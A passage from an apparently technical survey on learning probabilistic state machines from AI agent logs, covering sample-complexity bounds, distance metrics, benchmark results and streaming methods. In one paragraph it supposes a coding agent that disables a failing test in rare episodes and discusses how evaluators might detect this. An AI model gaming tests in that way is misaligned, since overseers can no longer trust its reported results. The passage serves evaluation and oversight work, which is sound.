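The horizon H has a moderate direct effect on M₀. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with H, but only its logarithm enters the formula. If H rose from 4 to 50 with everything else fixed, M₀ would grow less than eightfold. Storing the counts in compressed tables saves memory, but in the proof by Deb and colleagues, the test then needs about four times as many futures.

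### What the guarantee assumes

The episodes have to be independent and come from the same process. An agent that keeps notes from one episode to the next violates this condition, as does changing the agent's instructions halfway through the log. The logging policy must also choose its actions using only the machine's state.

Cipollone and colleagues also assume that the logging policy takes every action with positive probability in every state, because they want to recover the whole environment, including what happens after actions the agent rarely chooses. The edit-test-submit agent doesn't meet this condition, because it never submits untested code. When an action never occurs in some state, the algorithm's candidate for that transition has no logged futures and an infinite threshold, so the algorithm merges it with an arbitrary state. If the machine only has to describe the logged behaviour,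 we can delete these transitions.

The user must know the alphabet in advance, because A, O and R appear in the threshold. The algorithm also needs an upper bound on Q to set δ′. Without one, Cipollone and colleagues use 2(AO)^H, which is 320,000 states in the example instead of 10. Because Q appears only inside a logarithm, this increases M₀ by only about 40%.

Nobody knows μ and d_min for a real agent. AdaCT-H runs without them, but they determine whether the log is large enough, and the algorithm gives no warning when it is too small. Estimating them from the same log is unreliable. A pair that occurs in one episode out of 100,000 is missing from about 90% of logs with 10,000 episodes, so the rarest pair in the log may be far more common than the rarest pair in reality. If the algorithm has wrongly merged two similar states, the smallest distance between the remaining states will overstate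 μ. The machine is therefore guaranteed to be right only if no pair is rarer than one assumed value and no two states are closer together than another.

### A separate state for every time step

The machine in the theorem is minimal only among machines that count steps, so it can have more states than the one a reader would draw. Cipollone and colleagues add a special final observation after exactly H steps. Histories of different lengths then always have different futures, because a different number of steps remains. The states in effect count the steps, so a machine that returns to the same situation at every step needs a new copy of each state for each step.

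The edit-test-submit agent normally needs two states. If we fix the horizon at H events, with blanks after submission, it needs one state at the start, two after the first event (untested and tested), three after each later event except the last (untested, tested and submitted), and one after the last. That makes 3H − 2 states.

These copies also become rare. The agent is in the untested state at a late step only if every event so far was an edit, and each step multiplies the probability of this by 0.6. The rarest pair is a first test at the last step, with probability 0.6^(H−1) × 0.4. The last column below uses 2M₀/d_min with μ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05.

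| Horizon H | States | d_min | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 0.004 | 1.1 million |
| 20 | 58 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 280 million |
| 50 | 148 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row. With a horizon of 50, most of the data is needed to confirm that the agent still behaves as usual after dozens of consecutive edits, a sequence it almost never produces. AdaCT-H cannot use what it has learned about the untested state at step 3 to identify the untested state at step 40. Cipollone and colleagues also describe a variant that sets rare pairs aside, but it does not return the complete machine.

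Palmer and Goldberg's theorem suits this agent better because it allows loops. In the two-state machine, the rarest transition is another test after the first one, and 40% of episodes use it at least once. If we set ε to 0.75, ε/2 is still below 0.4, so no transition can be missing. With μ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives about 1.3 million episodes to learn the exact two-state structure, however long the episodes are. This is slightly more than AdaCT-H needs at a horizon of 10, and about 1/200 of what it needs at a horizon of 20.

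However, Palmer and Goldberg's algorithm needs n and μ in advance, and it can merge distinct states if the user sets μ too high. Their μ is also based on complete futures, so it can be much smaller than the μ for AdaCT-H, although both are 0.3 for this agent.

Deb and colleagues leave machines with loops to future work. They compared FlexFringe with a version of AdaCT-H on a small maze task, where the agent has to find cheese and restarts from a random place after each success. The two gave comparable results with a horizon of 6. At longer horizons FlexFringe did better because it could learn loops, though its heuristics have no such guarantee.

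## Which agents need far more episodes than others, and why?

The number of episodes in the corrected bound is proportional to 1/(d_min μ²). An agent can therefore need many more episodes than others if it rarely enters some state (small d_min) or if two of its states have futures that are hard to tell apart (small μ).

Two states can differ substantially even when μ is small. If they differ only in a distant event, thousands of improbable routes may lead to it, and the prefix distance accounts for only one route at a time.

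### The T-maze

The T-maze is a standard test of memory in reinforcement learning. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, and the goal is just above or just below the junction at the other end. The first observation is a cue that gives the goal's position, which the agent does not see again on its way to the junction. In the version that Deb and colleagues analyse, each corridor cell also produces one of two meaningless observations at random. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it turns towards the goal at the junction.

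Suppose the logging policy always walks towards the junction and then turns north or south with equal probability. After the cue "above", half the episodes end with a turn north and a reward, and after the cue "below" none do. Anyone comparing the ends of a few dozen episodes would notice this difference.

In a corridor of N cells, the prefix distance between the two states just after the cue is only 0.5^N, or about 0.001 for ten cells. It is this small because each complete future contains N − 1 random observations and one random turn, and so has probability 0.5^N. The distance is larger for states nearer the junction, but AdaCT-H works forwards from the start, so it has to separate the two cues where the distance is smallest. If it merges them there, it pools their futures, and no later comparison can recover the cue. In the resulting machine, a turn north earns a reward half the time,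 whatever the agent saw at the start.

The distance shrinks because of the random events between the cue and its consequence, not because of the delay alone. If every corridor cell produced the same observation, only two futures could follow each cue, and the distance would be 0.5 for a corridor of any length.

The agent's own random choices have the same effect. In their 2024 version, Deb and colleagues consider a corridor without noise and an agent that moves at random. From the middle of the corridor, the agent can reveal the cue by walking back to the start or on to the goal. They give such a path a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1/64, which halves with each additional step. This figure assumes two equally likely moves at each step. With all four directions equally likely, it would be 0.25⁶, or about 1/4,100.

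A coding agent that reads an instruction early and acts on it only after fifty varied tool calls presents the same difficulty.

### Looking for an event anywhere in the future

Deb and colleagues solve this problem by comparing the probabilities of whole sets of futures. In formal language theory a set of strings is called a language, so they call their distance a language metric. For two distributions p and p′ over futures, and a chosen list of sets, it is

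L(p, p′) = max |p(X) − p′(X)|, over all sets X in the list

where p(X) is the total probability of the futures in X. Several familiar distances are special cases:

- If every set contains one complete future, the result is the L∞ distance.
- If every set contains all futures with a given beginning, it is the prefix distance.
- If the list contains every possible set, it is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that any event can show.

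The total variation distance detects every difference, but its list of probabilities is far too long to estimate in full from a log. Deb and colleagues therefore build shorter lists from simple patterns, using two settings, one of which determines how much of a single step a pattern can specify. The last column below gives the number of patterns for the T-maze, which has 4 actions, 5 observations and 2 reward values.

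| Level | A pattern specifies | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an action, an observation or a reward | 11 |
| 2 | any one or two of these | 49 |
| 3 | any one, two or all three | 89 |

The other setting, j, is the largest number of patterns that a set can require in a given order. Anything can come before, between or after those patterns. With j = 1, a set might contain every future that includes a test, and raising j to 2 allows a set of every future in which the agent edits and later submits. The list grows roughly as (AOR)^j, where A, O and R are the numbers of actions, observations and reward values. At level 3, with j as large as the number of remaining steps, the metric separates states at least as well as the prefix distance does.

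In the T-maze, one pattern is enough to distinguish the two cues. The set of futures in which the agent moves north and receives a reward in the same step has probability 0.5 after one cue and 0 after the other, however long the corridor is. The pattern has to combine the action with the reward. At level 1 with j = 1, the distance between the cues is zero, because after either cue half of the futures contain a move north and half contain a reward. A list of patterns that is too simple would therefore merge the cues even with unlimited data.

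The new test treats two samples of futures as distinct if their observed distance is at least

√(2 ln(2K/δ′)/m)

where K is the number of sets in the list, m is the size of the smaller sample and δ′ is the allowed error. This has the same form as the old threshold, but for a fixed j, K doesn't grow with the horizon. The table gives the number of episodes at which the gap between the two cues reaches the threshold, with δ′ = 0.05 and the 49 patterns of level 2.

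| Corridor cells | Prefix distance | Episodes, prefix distance | Episodes, language metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 110,000 | 120 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 190 million | 120 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 120 |

ALERGIA falls between the two because it compares next symbols after matching histories. A ten-cell corridor has 512 possible sequences of meaningless observations. To detect a gap of 0.5 at the junction, ALERGIA needs about 30 visits to each sequence after each cue, or roughly 30,000 episodes. That is far fewer than 190 million, but it still doubles with each additional cell.

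### Results in five domains

Deb and colleagues tested AdaCT-H with the language metric (level 3, j = 1) against FlexFringe and against AdaCT-H with the prefix distance and compressed counts. They used five small environments that require memory:

- In Corridor, the agent dodges an enemy whose habits change after each encounter.
- T-maze(c) is the T-maze without the random corridor observations.
- In Cookie, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms.
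- Cheese is a maze in which several places look the same.
- Mini-hall has 12 combinations of room and direction, plus a goal, but only 6 observations.

Each cell gives the number of states in the learned machine, the average reward of a policy planned with it, and the learning time. The maximum reward is 4 in T-maze(c) and 1 elsewhere.

| Domain (horizon) | FlexFringe | Prefix distance | Language metric |
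|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (5) | 11 states, 1.0, 0.03 s | 11 states, 1.0, 0.3 s | 11 states, 1.0, 0.01 s |
| T-maze(c) (5) | 29 states, 0.0, 0.11 s | 104 states, 4.0, 10.1 s | 18 states, 4.0, 0.26 s |
| Cookie (9) | 220 states, 1.0, 0.36 s | 116 states, 1.0, 6.05 s | 91 states, 1.0, 0.08 s |
| Cheese (6) | 669 states, 0.69, 19.28 s | 1,158 states, 0.40, 207.4 s | 1,178 states, 0.87, 12.11 s |
| Mini-hall (15) | 897 states, 0.33, 25.79 s | over 1,800 s | 6,098 states, 0.86, 29.90 s |

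The language metric gave the highest or joint-highest reward in every domain. The contrast was clearest in T-maze(c), where the policy from FlexFringe's machine earned no reward. Deb and colleagues attribute this to FlexFringe's heuristics, which are not designed to preserve reward.

The sizes are less consistent. The language metric's machines were the smallest in T-maze(c) and Cookie, but in Cheese and Mini-hall they were much larger than FlexFringe's, which can contain loops. A high reward shows only that a machine keeps the information a good policy needs. The machine may not be minimal, and few readers could understand one with 6,098 states.

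Another experiment used the T-maze with random observations and only 100 episodes. With the language metric, the number of states was about 2H, where H is the horizon, which is optimal, for corridors of up to 100 cells, whereas with the prefix distance both the number of states and the running time grew exponentially.

The published thresholds do not predict this result. With 50 episodes per cue and δ′ = 0.05, the threshold for the language metric is 0.57, slightly more than the true gap of 0.5, so the test should usually have merged the cues. The experiment presumably used a lower threshold. That would also explain why the prefix distance produced too many states, since a high threshold would have produced too few with so small a log.

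### Parity, which short tests cannot detect

Short patterns do not work for every agent. To prove a lower bound on the number of episodes needed, Cipollone and colleagues construct an environment whose states differ substantially, but no short test can detect the difference.

In this environment, the agent sees a random 0 or 1 at each of L steps. A hidden code marks some of the steps, and the machine tracks whether the number of 1s at marked steps is even or odd, for which two states per step are enough. At the end, the agent chooses action A or B. If the count is even, A wins with probability (1 + ξ)/2 and B with probability (1 − ξ)/2. If it is odd, the probabilities are swapped. The logging policy chooses between A and B at random.

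For example, suppose there are three steps, the first and third are marked, and ξ = 0.2. The first bit determines whether the count starts out even or odd. From the even state, A wins 60% of the time if the third bit is 0 and 40% if it is 1. From the odd state, these figures are reversed. Since the third bit is random, A wins 50% of the time overall from either state. We can tell the two states apart only by looking at the third bit, the action and the result together.

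With more marked steps, a test has to use every marked bit still to come. If it ignores even one, the two possible values of that bit cancel out the difference. The patterns of the language metric hardly help, because almost every sequence of twenty random bits contains a 0. The futures with "a 0, and later a win for A" are therefore nearly the same as the futures in which A wins.

Models that use only the most recent observations also do badly, because a marked step outside the window carries a bit that could change the answer. Cipollone and colleagues note that a suffix tree, which predicts from recent observations, can need exponentially many branches for parity, while an automaton needs a number of states proportional to the horizon.

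For L = 20 and ξ = 0.2, the total variation distance between the even and odd states is 0.2 at every step. The prefix distance after the first bit is 0.2/2²⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. A test based on the prefix distance would need around 3 × 10¹⁵ visits to each state.

We can identify the code from far fewer episodes than that. We could try all 2²⁰ codes, about a million, and count how often each predicts the better action. The true code is right 60% of the time and every other code 50%, so about 3,400 episodes are enough to identify it with 95% confidence. The search is difficult because the number of codes doubles with every additional step.

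The lower bound itself, Theorem 9, is about finding a good policy. The full construction adds a second branch, in which the agent has to identify the better of two actions. If the log contains fewer than on the order of

H/μ + C H²/ε²

episodes, then for some environment of this kind, any algorithm that returns a deterministic policy has at least a one in four chance of missing the best reward by more than ε. Here C is the concentrability, the largest factor by which the best policy visits any state-and-symbol pair more often than the logging policy does. The μ in this formula adds up the differences over all futures, so it equals 2ξ and does not shrink with L.

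The theorem shows that some dependence on μ is unavoidable, but its lower bound is far below the corrected upper bound. The upper bound grows as 1/μ² and uses the prefix distance, which is exponentially smaller in this environment. The lower bound is probably also too low, since even telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/ξ².

### Machines that look alike to every statistical query

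A learner in the statistical-query model receives only averages of functions it chooses, taken over all examples and accurate to within a chosen tolerance. Merge tests use a log in much the same way, because they depend only on how often certain events occur. Earlier work had shown that automata that compute parity are hard for statistical-query learners.

*On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that the transitions alone can make a machine hard to learn. A semiautomaton has states and transitions but no outputs. Each example gives the learner a random start state, a random input and the state in which the machine ends. In the paper's construction, each symbol corresponds to a pair of states, and a coin toss for each machine decides whether the symbol swaps the two or does nothing.

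After T random symbols, the probability that two such machines with N states end in the same state is within (1 − 1/(2N))^T of 1/N. With ten states and 300 symbols, this deviation is below one in 3.6 million, so knowing one machine barely helps predict the other. Giapitzakis and colleagues construct N! machines that are nearly uncorrelated in this way, using an alphabet of about N³ ln N symbols. Any statistical-query learner for these machines needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance too small to achieve with a log of polynomial size.

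The result suggests that better frequency tests will not produce an efficient method for every machine. It doesn't mean that typical agents are hard to learn, because an agent's log usually gives more information than these examples. The log records what the agent did in every state it passed through.

### Differences that the log never tests

If μ is zero, no number of episodes is enough. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives the example of a simplified T-maze in which the agent can only wait or run. Waiting always produces a random observation. Running reveals the cue from the first step in one model of the maze, but produces another random observation in a second model that has no memory.

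If the agent always waits, it enters each of the two cue states in half of the episodes, so the log covers both states well. But any given log is equally probable under both models, so someone who starts out thinking the models equally likely should still think so after a billion episodes.

Merging the two cue states is correct if the machine only has to describe the logged behaviour, because the same futures follow both, but wrong for predicting what would happen if the agent ran.

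Murjani and Patel found that μ was exactly zero in three of their four test environments. In the fourth, the logging policy reached only one state at each time step, so there was nothing to compare. They also provide an algorithm that checks whether a policy can distinguish two candidate models. It follows both models at once along every path the policy can take, looking for an action the policy uses that has different observation probabilities in the two models. Its running time is proportional to the product of the two models' sizes. When a broader policy is allowed, it also returns the shortest experiment that would distinguish the models.

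Random exploration can find such an experiment, but the chance falls quickly the longer the experiment is. In a corridor where the decisive action comes at step d, an agent that chooses between two actions at random performs the right sequence with probability about 2⁻ᵈ. With d = 8 and 25 episodes, random exploration typically favoured the true model by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 10¹⁵ for running the right experiment every time.

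### Leaving out the rare states

Rarely visited states pose a different problem, because no distance measure can make up for missing visits. Cipollone and colleagues therefore propose an approximate variant, AdaCT-H-A, which learns only the states that the logging policy is reasonably likely to reach.

The user supplies an accuracy ε and upper bounds on the number of states Q and the concentrability C. At each time step, the algorithm adds one side state. In the version by Deb and colleagues, any candidate whose share of the log is below

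3ε/(10 QAOC)

goes to the side state without a test, and the episode stays in side states until it ends. The algorithm compares all other candidates as before. The aim is that a policy planned with the incomplete machine loses at most ε/2 in expected reward.

The original sample size for this variant relied on the same mistaken step as Theorem 6. The corrected number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, is proportional to

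QAOC · ln K/(εμ²)

with the language metric. For the prefix distance, H replaces ln K. The rarest pair's probability, d_min, no longer appears, because the algorithm doesn't try to learn pairs below the cutoff.

If we only want to describe the logged behaviour, the policy of interest is the logging policy itself, so C = 1. The proof then implies that at most a fraction ε/2 of episodes reach a side state. For the edit-test-submit agent with a horizon of 50, learning the complete machine took 2.7 × 10¹⁵ episodes. If we allow 1% of episodes to reach side states, a similar calculation gives about 4.3 billion.

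This reduces the number enormously, but it is still impractical. The algorithm has to divide the 1% among all 592 possible state-symbol pairs, so the cutoff for each is tiny. At a horizon of 10, the rarest pair has a probability of 0.004, well above the cutoff, so the algorithm would leave nothing out.

### When the rare behaviour is the one that matters

Side states work well when rare behaviour has little effect on the result, as in planning for average reward. But safety evaluators often care about rare behaviour. Suppose a coding agent disables a failing test in one episode out of 10,000. With any cutoff above that frequency, AdaCT-H-A sends these episodes to a side state, along with all other rare behaviour. The machine then shows how often the agent did something unusual, but not what it did next.

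Lowering the cutoff raises the number of episodes needed again. A log of 6,390 episodes, the size of the UK AI Security Institute's case study, has only a 47% chance of containing this behaviour. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 30,000 episodes. ALERGIA needs 82 visits to detect a gap of 0.3 (at α = 0.05) between what the agent does next and what it does in some other state, and 82 visits take about 820,000 episodes.

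The concentrability, C, makes this worse if the agent will later work under different conditions. If a situation occurs in one of 10,000 logged episodes but in one of 100 after deployment, C is at least 100, and the bound for AdaCT-H-A grows by the same factor. C cannot be calculated from the log, because it depends on conditions that have not occurred yet.

It is usually more efficient to change what goes into the log. If evaluators can start episodes in the rare situation, 82 visits take 82 episodes. They have to analyse these episodes separately or reweight them, since mixing them into the ordinary log would distort the estimated probabilities. They also need to know in advance which situation to look for. If nobody has anticipated the rare behaviour, the side states can still identify a small set of unusual episodes for a person to read.

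## How well do the algorithms do with realistic amounts of data?

With 20,000 to 100,000 episodes, state merging often comes close to the best possible result on random machines with a few dozen states. On a few smaller machines, several hundred episodes were enough to find the exact structure. The guarantees in the theorems would require billions of episodes or more. Most of this evidence comes from artificial machines, because we can compare the learned machine with the true one.

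### The PAutomaC competition

PAutomaC was a 2012 competition in learning probabilistic automata. *PAUTOMAC* (Verwer, Eyraud and de la Higuera, 2013) describes the competition's 48 problems, each based on a random machine with 6 to 73 states and 4 to 23 symbols. Participants received 20,000 training strings for 35 of the problems and 100,000 for the other 13. A third of the machines were PDFAs, a third were hidden Markov models, and the rest were other non-deterministic automata.

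Participants also received 1,000 different test strings for each problem and had to assign a probability to each. The score was the perplexity

2^(−Σₓ P(x) log₂ C(x))

where P(x) is the true probability of test string x and C(x) is the submitted one, both rescaled to add up to one over the test set. Lower is better, and the best possible score is the one for C = P. On problem 18, a PDFA with 25 states and 20 symbols, the best possible score was 57.329. A baseline that predicts each symbol from the previous two scored 65.941.

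The winners, Shibata and Yoshinaka, used Gibbs sampling. Their program repeatedly drew random state paths for the training strings and averaged the predictions of the resulting non-deterministic machines. This predicts well but doesn't produce a single small graph to read. The best state-merging entry, from team Llorens, was a version of ALERGIA that chose the merge that passed the most tests. It beat the winners on 9 of the 16 deterministic problems, but on only 2 of the other 32.

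These rankings are now out of date. Verwer and Hammerschmidt reran all 48 problems with FlexFringe in 2025, using both the original ALERGIA and an improved version. The improved version starts with the most-visited nodes, sets aside nodes with fewer than 25 visits, and pools rare symbols separately for each state. The table gives the perplexities for four of the deterministic problems.

| Problem | States, symbols | Training strings | Best possible | Original ALERGIA | Team Llorens | Improved ALERGIA |
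|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 47, 20 | 20,000 | 31.81 | 76.53 | 32.55 | 31.84 |
| 13 | 63, 4 | 100,000 | 62.81 | 65.01 | 62.82 | 64.76 |
| 18 | 25, 20 | 100,000 | 57.33 | 67.04 | 57.33 | 57.33 |
| 35 | 47, 20 | 20,000 | 33.78 | 72.29 | 34.30 | 33.80 |

The original algorithm did worse than the two-symbol baseline on 7 of the 16 deterministic problems. Verwer and Hammerschmidt think this was probably because of bad merges between rarely visited states. The improved version came within 0.1 of the best possible score on 14 of the 16, without tuning the significance level. Team Llorens had fallen clearly behind on three deterministic problems, the only ones with at least 20 symbols and just 20,000 strings. The improved version came close to the optimum on all three, so the training data was sufficient.

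Results were worse when the true machine was non-deterministic. On problem 34, with 64 states and 21 symbols, the best possible score was 19.96. The Gibbs sampler scored 19.97, while FlexFringe's four improved methods scored between 22.63 and 43.01.

PAutomaC did not score the structure of the learned machines, and a machine can have near-perfect perplexity but the wrong number of states. Suppose a learned machine gives half the true probability to a group of strings that together occur once in 10,000 episodes. At a perplexity of 57.33, this error raises the perplexity by only about 0.001.

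The random machines may also be easier to learn than real agents. The organisers drew the probabilities in each state at random and gave each machine only 20 to 80% of the possible state-symbol pairs, so two states usually differ in which symbols can follow. A real agent can have states that differ in only one probability.

### Learning from a stream of episodes

The methods described so far need the whole log at the start. Baumgartner and Verwer's algorithm instead reads episodes in batches and produces a new machine after each batch. It keeps only a small part of the prefix tree in memory. It adds new nodes only as children of red or blue nodes, and a node needs a minimum number of visits before it can become blue.

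The program stores each node's futures in count-min sketches to keep track of what happens beyond the edge of this partial tree. A count-min sketch is a table of counters with d rows and w columns. To record a future, the program uses a different hash function for each row to select one cell in that row, and adds one to each selected cell. To look up how often a future occurred, it reads the same cells and takes the smallest value. Other futures may share some of these cells, so the result can be too high but never too low.

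With w = ⌈e/β⌉ columns and d = ⌈ln(1/γ)⌉ rows, the excess is at most a fraction β of all recorded futures, with probability at least 1 − γ. For β = γ = 0.01, this requires 272 columns and 5 rows, or 1,360 counters, regardless of how many episodes pass through the node.

Each node has one table for futures of length one, another for length two, and so on. The program applies ALERGIA's test to the shorter futures first and stops if it finds a difference. In a variant for long futures, sequences with similar sets of symbols are likely to share a cell, which saves time but loses some information about the order of events.

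The tables also make merges easy to reverse. To merge two nodes, the program adds their tables cell by cell, and to undo the merge it subtracts one again. After each batch, it:

1. tries to repeat the merges and promotions from the previous round
2. discards any that now fail the statistical test
3. sets aside any that are impossible for the moment, for example because a node is no longer blue, and retries them as the machine changes
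4. continues with new merges and promotions until none are left
5. saves the machine, undoes everything and reads the next batch.

For example, suppose the edit-test-submit agent's episodes arrive in batches of 40. After the first batch, the start state has about 100 visits and the state after the first test has 40, even if we pool all visits that belong together. ALERGIA's threshold at α = 0.05 is 0.35, so a difference of 0.3 in submission rates does not prevent a merge. After the second batch the threshold is 0.25, so the program rejects the same merge, but if it could not undo merges, it would still have only one state.

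*Learning State Machines via Efficient Hashing of Future Traces* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2022) presents a first version of the method, which did not undo merges. Across the PAutomaC problems, its perplexity averaged 2.3 above the optimum with sketches and 3.1 above with ALERGIA's own test. ALERGIA with the whole log in memory averaged 0.63 above the optimum.

In later experiments, undoing merges improved both ALERGIA and the sketches, but it helped ALERGIA more. Sketches still did better on most problems, though by a smaller margin. ALERGIA looks ahead by comparing successor nodes, many of which do not exist yet in a partial tree, whereas a sketch already contains the next few events. With the whole log, ALERGIA with look-ahead and the sketches performed similarly, and both did far better than the earlier streaming test, which had wide confidence intervals.

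Streaming needs much less memory. These are the peak figures for the sketch method:

| Problem | Whole log | Streaming with undoing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 MB | 13 MB |
| 11 | 1.1 GB | 29 MB |
| 18 | 3.1 GB | 123 MB |
| 34 | 2.4 GB | 44 MB |

The streaming sketch method is also faster, taking 78 seconds for all 48 problems, compared with 3 minutes 40 seconds for the same method on whole logs. But Baumgartner and Verwer report that streaming is slightly less accurate than ALERGIA on the whole log. On problem 20, a hidden Markov model, the streaming perplexity was about 40 too high. If the log fits in memory, learning from all of it at once is safer.

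### How many episodes it takes to find the right states

Castro and Gavaldà (2008), in *Towards Feasible PAC-Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, directly tested how large a sample a learner needs before it first finds the true structure. They generated ten samples of each size from three machines with 8 to 10 states. Their algorithm, an ancestor of AdaCT, does not need to know μ, but they gave it the true number of states.

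The algorithm found the complete structure of the 8-state machine, the Reber grammar, about half the time with 100 episodes and consistently with 200. Its estimated probabilities were within 0.05 of the true values with 200 episodes and within 0.01 with 1,000. It found the structure of a 10-state maze in nine of ten samples with 300 episodes and in all ten with 1,000. Results for the third machine, a hidden Markov model, were similar.

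The choice of distance clearly affected how many episodes the algorithm needed. When Castro and Gavaldà compared only complete futures in the maze, without also comparing their beginnings, the algorithm needed about 1,300 episodes to be right more than half the time.

Larger state machines need more data, and the number of learned states may not settle at the right value. In *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2016) used a version of ALERGIA to learn models of two versions of a simulated slot machine, one with 103 true states and the other with 161. With the significance level fixed at 0.5, the number of learned states grew roughly as N^0.27 for the first and N^0.4 for the second, where N is the number of logged symbols. Ten times as much data therefore gave about 1.9 times as many states for the first and 2.5 times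 as many for the second. If this growth continued, the learned models would eventually have more states than the true ones.

Lowering the significance level as the log grows prevents this in the long run. Mao and colleagues also tried a level of 10,000/N, where N is the number of symbols in the log. This gives 0.5 for 20,000 symbols and 0.001 for ten million. A level that falls faster gives a stronger guarantee in the limit, but they warn that it can lead to machines with far too few states when data is limited.

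Even a machine with the right states can give wrong answers to some questions. In an example based on one by Mao and colleagues, the true machine is a fair coin, and the learned one gives heads a probability of 0.51. As the number of tosses grows, the probability that at least 50.5% of them are heads approaches zero under the true machine but one under the learned machine.

### Why the bounds are so much larger

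Castro and Gavaldà estimate that Clark and Thollard's theorem requires about 10²⁴ episodes for a machine with six states and two symbols, with ε = δ = μ = 0.1 and an expected length of six. Their own algorithm needed a few hundred episodes for the maze and the hidden Markov model, compared with about 400,000 for an earlier algorithm. However, the formula in their own theorem gives about 2 × 10²⁵ episodes for the six-state machine with the same parameters.

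Most of that number comes from two requirements that did not apply in the experiments. The proof has to cover states that receive as little as about one six-trillionth of the sample, which contributes a factor of 6 × 10¹². It also requires every probability in the common states to be accurate to about 0.000004, which contributes another factor of 5 × 10¹⁰. In the experiments, the algorithm only had to find the structure of a small machine and estimate its probabilities to within a few hundredths.

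PAutomaC problem 18 shows a similar gap. Baumgartner and Verwer adapt a formula from Palmer and Goldberg for the batch size that their streaming method needs. With 25 states, 20 symbols plus the end of the string, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 3.6 billion episodes per batch. Team Llorens had 100,000 episodes and scored 57.332, which is 0.003 above the optimum. That implies a variation distance of at most about 0.01 from the true probabilities on the rescaled test set, well below ε. The test set covers only 1,000 strings, so the comparison indicates the scale of the gap but doesn't prove that the whole distribution was equally accurate.

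Some of the gap comes from loose inequalities. Baumgartner and Verwer bound the probability of a false merge with an inequality that uses only the variance, and the bound falls in proportion to 1/m for m visits. For problem 18, the probability must be below one in 11 million for each pair of states. With a gap of 0.3 and α = 0.05, their bound reaches this level at about 61 million visits to each state, even if we ignore the sketches, whereas Hoeffding's inequality reaches it at about 500.

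Union bounds add up the error probabilities of all the comparisons. They usually matter less because the number of comparisons appears inside a logarithm. Castro and Gavaldà tighten the bound by counting only the beginnings of futures that appear in the log, while AdaCT-H's threshold counts every possible beginning.

The dependence on the remaining factor, μ, is unavoidable for any algorithm with a structure like the existing ones, as Balle, Castro and Gavaldà prove in *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata*. Algorithms that need μ as an input require enough data for the smallest difference the user wants to detect, even if the actual states differ much more. An algorithm that adapts to the log can stop earlier when states are easy to tell apart, but it still needs more data when they are similar.

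Learning one agent's model from a few hundred episodes therefore doesn't guarantee that the same number will be enough for another agent. The first agent's states may just have been easy to tell apart.

### Checks when the true machine is unknown

For a real agent, we can't compare the learned machine with the true one, but we can look for signs of a bad result.

**Held-out likelihood.** We can learn the machine from, say, 80% of the episodes and calculate the average natural log probability it gives to the rest. A model of the edit-test-submit agent that remembers only the last event scores about 0.38 lower per episode than the true machine. Over 200 held-out episodes, the total difference is about 76, which is far too large to be due to chance.

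The check is much worse at detecting false splits. If we learn from 1,000 episodes and split one of the agent's states into two identical copies, the score falls by only about 0.001 per episode. Held-out data is also more likely than the full log to miss rare behaviour, because it contains fewer episodes.

An episode with a transition that never occurred in training has probability zero under the learned machine, so the machine needs smoothing, which gives unseen events a small probability. Verwer and colleagues warn that the score can then depend mainly on the smoothing. We also don't know the best possible score for a real agent, although we do in PAutomaC, so we can only compare models with each other.

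A non-deterministic model is useful in this comparison. Verwer and colleagues suggest that if it predicts better than the state-merged machine, the data may come from a non-deterministic source. This is only an indication, because in PAutomaC the true machine was deterministic about 80% of the time when team Llorens's deterministic method did best.

To test whether the result is stable, we can learn a machine from each of several random subsets of the episodes and compare the machines. We should compare which common histories share a state as well as the number of states, because two machines of the same size can group the histories differently.

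If the log is too small, the machines can agree on a wrong answer. In logs of 100 episodes, ALERGIA's direct comparison of "edit" and "test" gives the same wrong answer about eight times out of nine. When episodes are drawn with replacement, the test also treats copies of one episode as independent evidence. Splitting the log into separate halves avoids this, but each half has only half the data.

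**Growth in the number of states.** We can learn a machine from a tenth of the log, then from two tenths, and so on, and plot the number of states. Castro and Gavaldà did something similar with an online travel agency's web log, which contained 91 types of request. Their machine had 35 states with 40,000 sessions and 54 with 100,000, and there was no sign of the number levelling off.

If the number of learned states keeps growing with more data, the algorithm may be finding more real states, a fixed α may be producing false splits, or no finite machine may fit. The slot-machine results show that this growth can happen even when the true machine is finite. The number of states can also level off before all of them have been found. At α = 0.05, ALERGIA needs 82 visits to each state to detect a gap of 0.3 and 738 to detect a gap of 0.1. If these are the only two gaps left to find, the number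 of states will stay the same between 82 and 738 visits per state and then rise again.

If the algorithm learns the same machine across a wide range of significance levels α, few of its merges were close decisions. If the machine changes a lot, we should look at the states that appear and disappear.

However, some errors remain at every reasonable setting. Two states with 1,000 visits each and a gap of 0.05 still merge at α = 0.5, where the threshold is 0.053. Nodes with one or two visits also merge at that level, whatever the agent did there. Checking the merge scores therefore helps, because merges with a score near zero had little evidence to support them, as in the failed example by Hammerschmidt and colleagues. We can also change the test. On PAutomaC problem 13, the improved ALERGIA scored 64.76 and AIC scored 62.82 with the same training data.

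We can generate a new log of the same size from the learned machine and see whether the algorithm recovers that machine. If it can't, the original log was probably too small for a machine of that complexity. But if the algorithm wrongly merged two states when learning from the original log, the new log comes from a machine with those states already merged, so the check can succeed even though the machine is wrong.

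## Does the learned machine describe the agent, its surroundings or its inner workings?

A machine learned from a log describes the agent and its environment together. The agent chooses an action, the environment determines the result, and the agent sees that result before it chooses again. A machine that predicts the whole sequence therefore needs states for the memory of both. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three machines for the same interaction:

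- The environment's machine predicts observations from actions.
- The agent's machine predicts actions from observations.
- The joint machine predicts actions and observations together and has no inputs.

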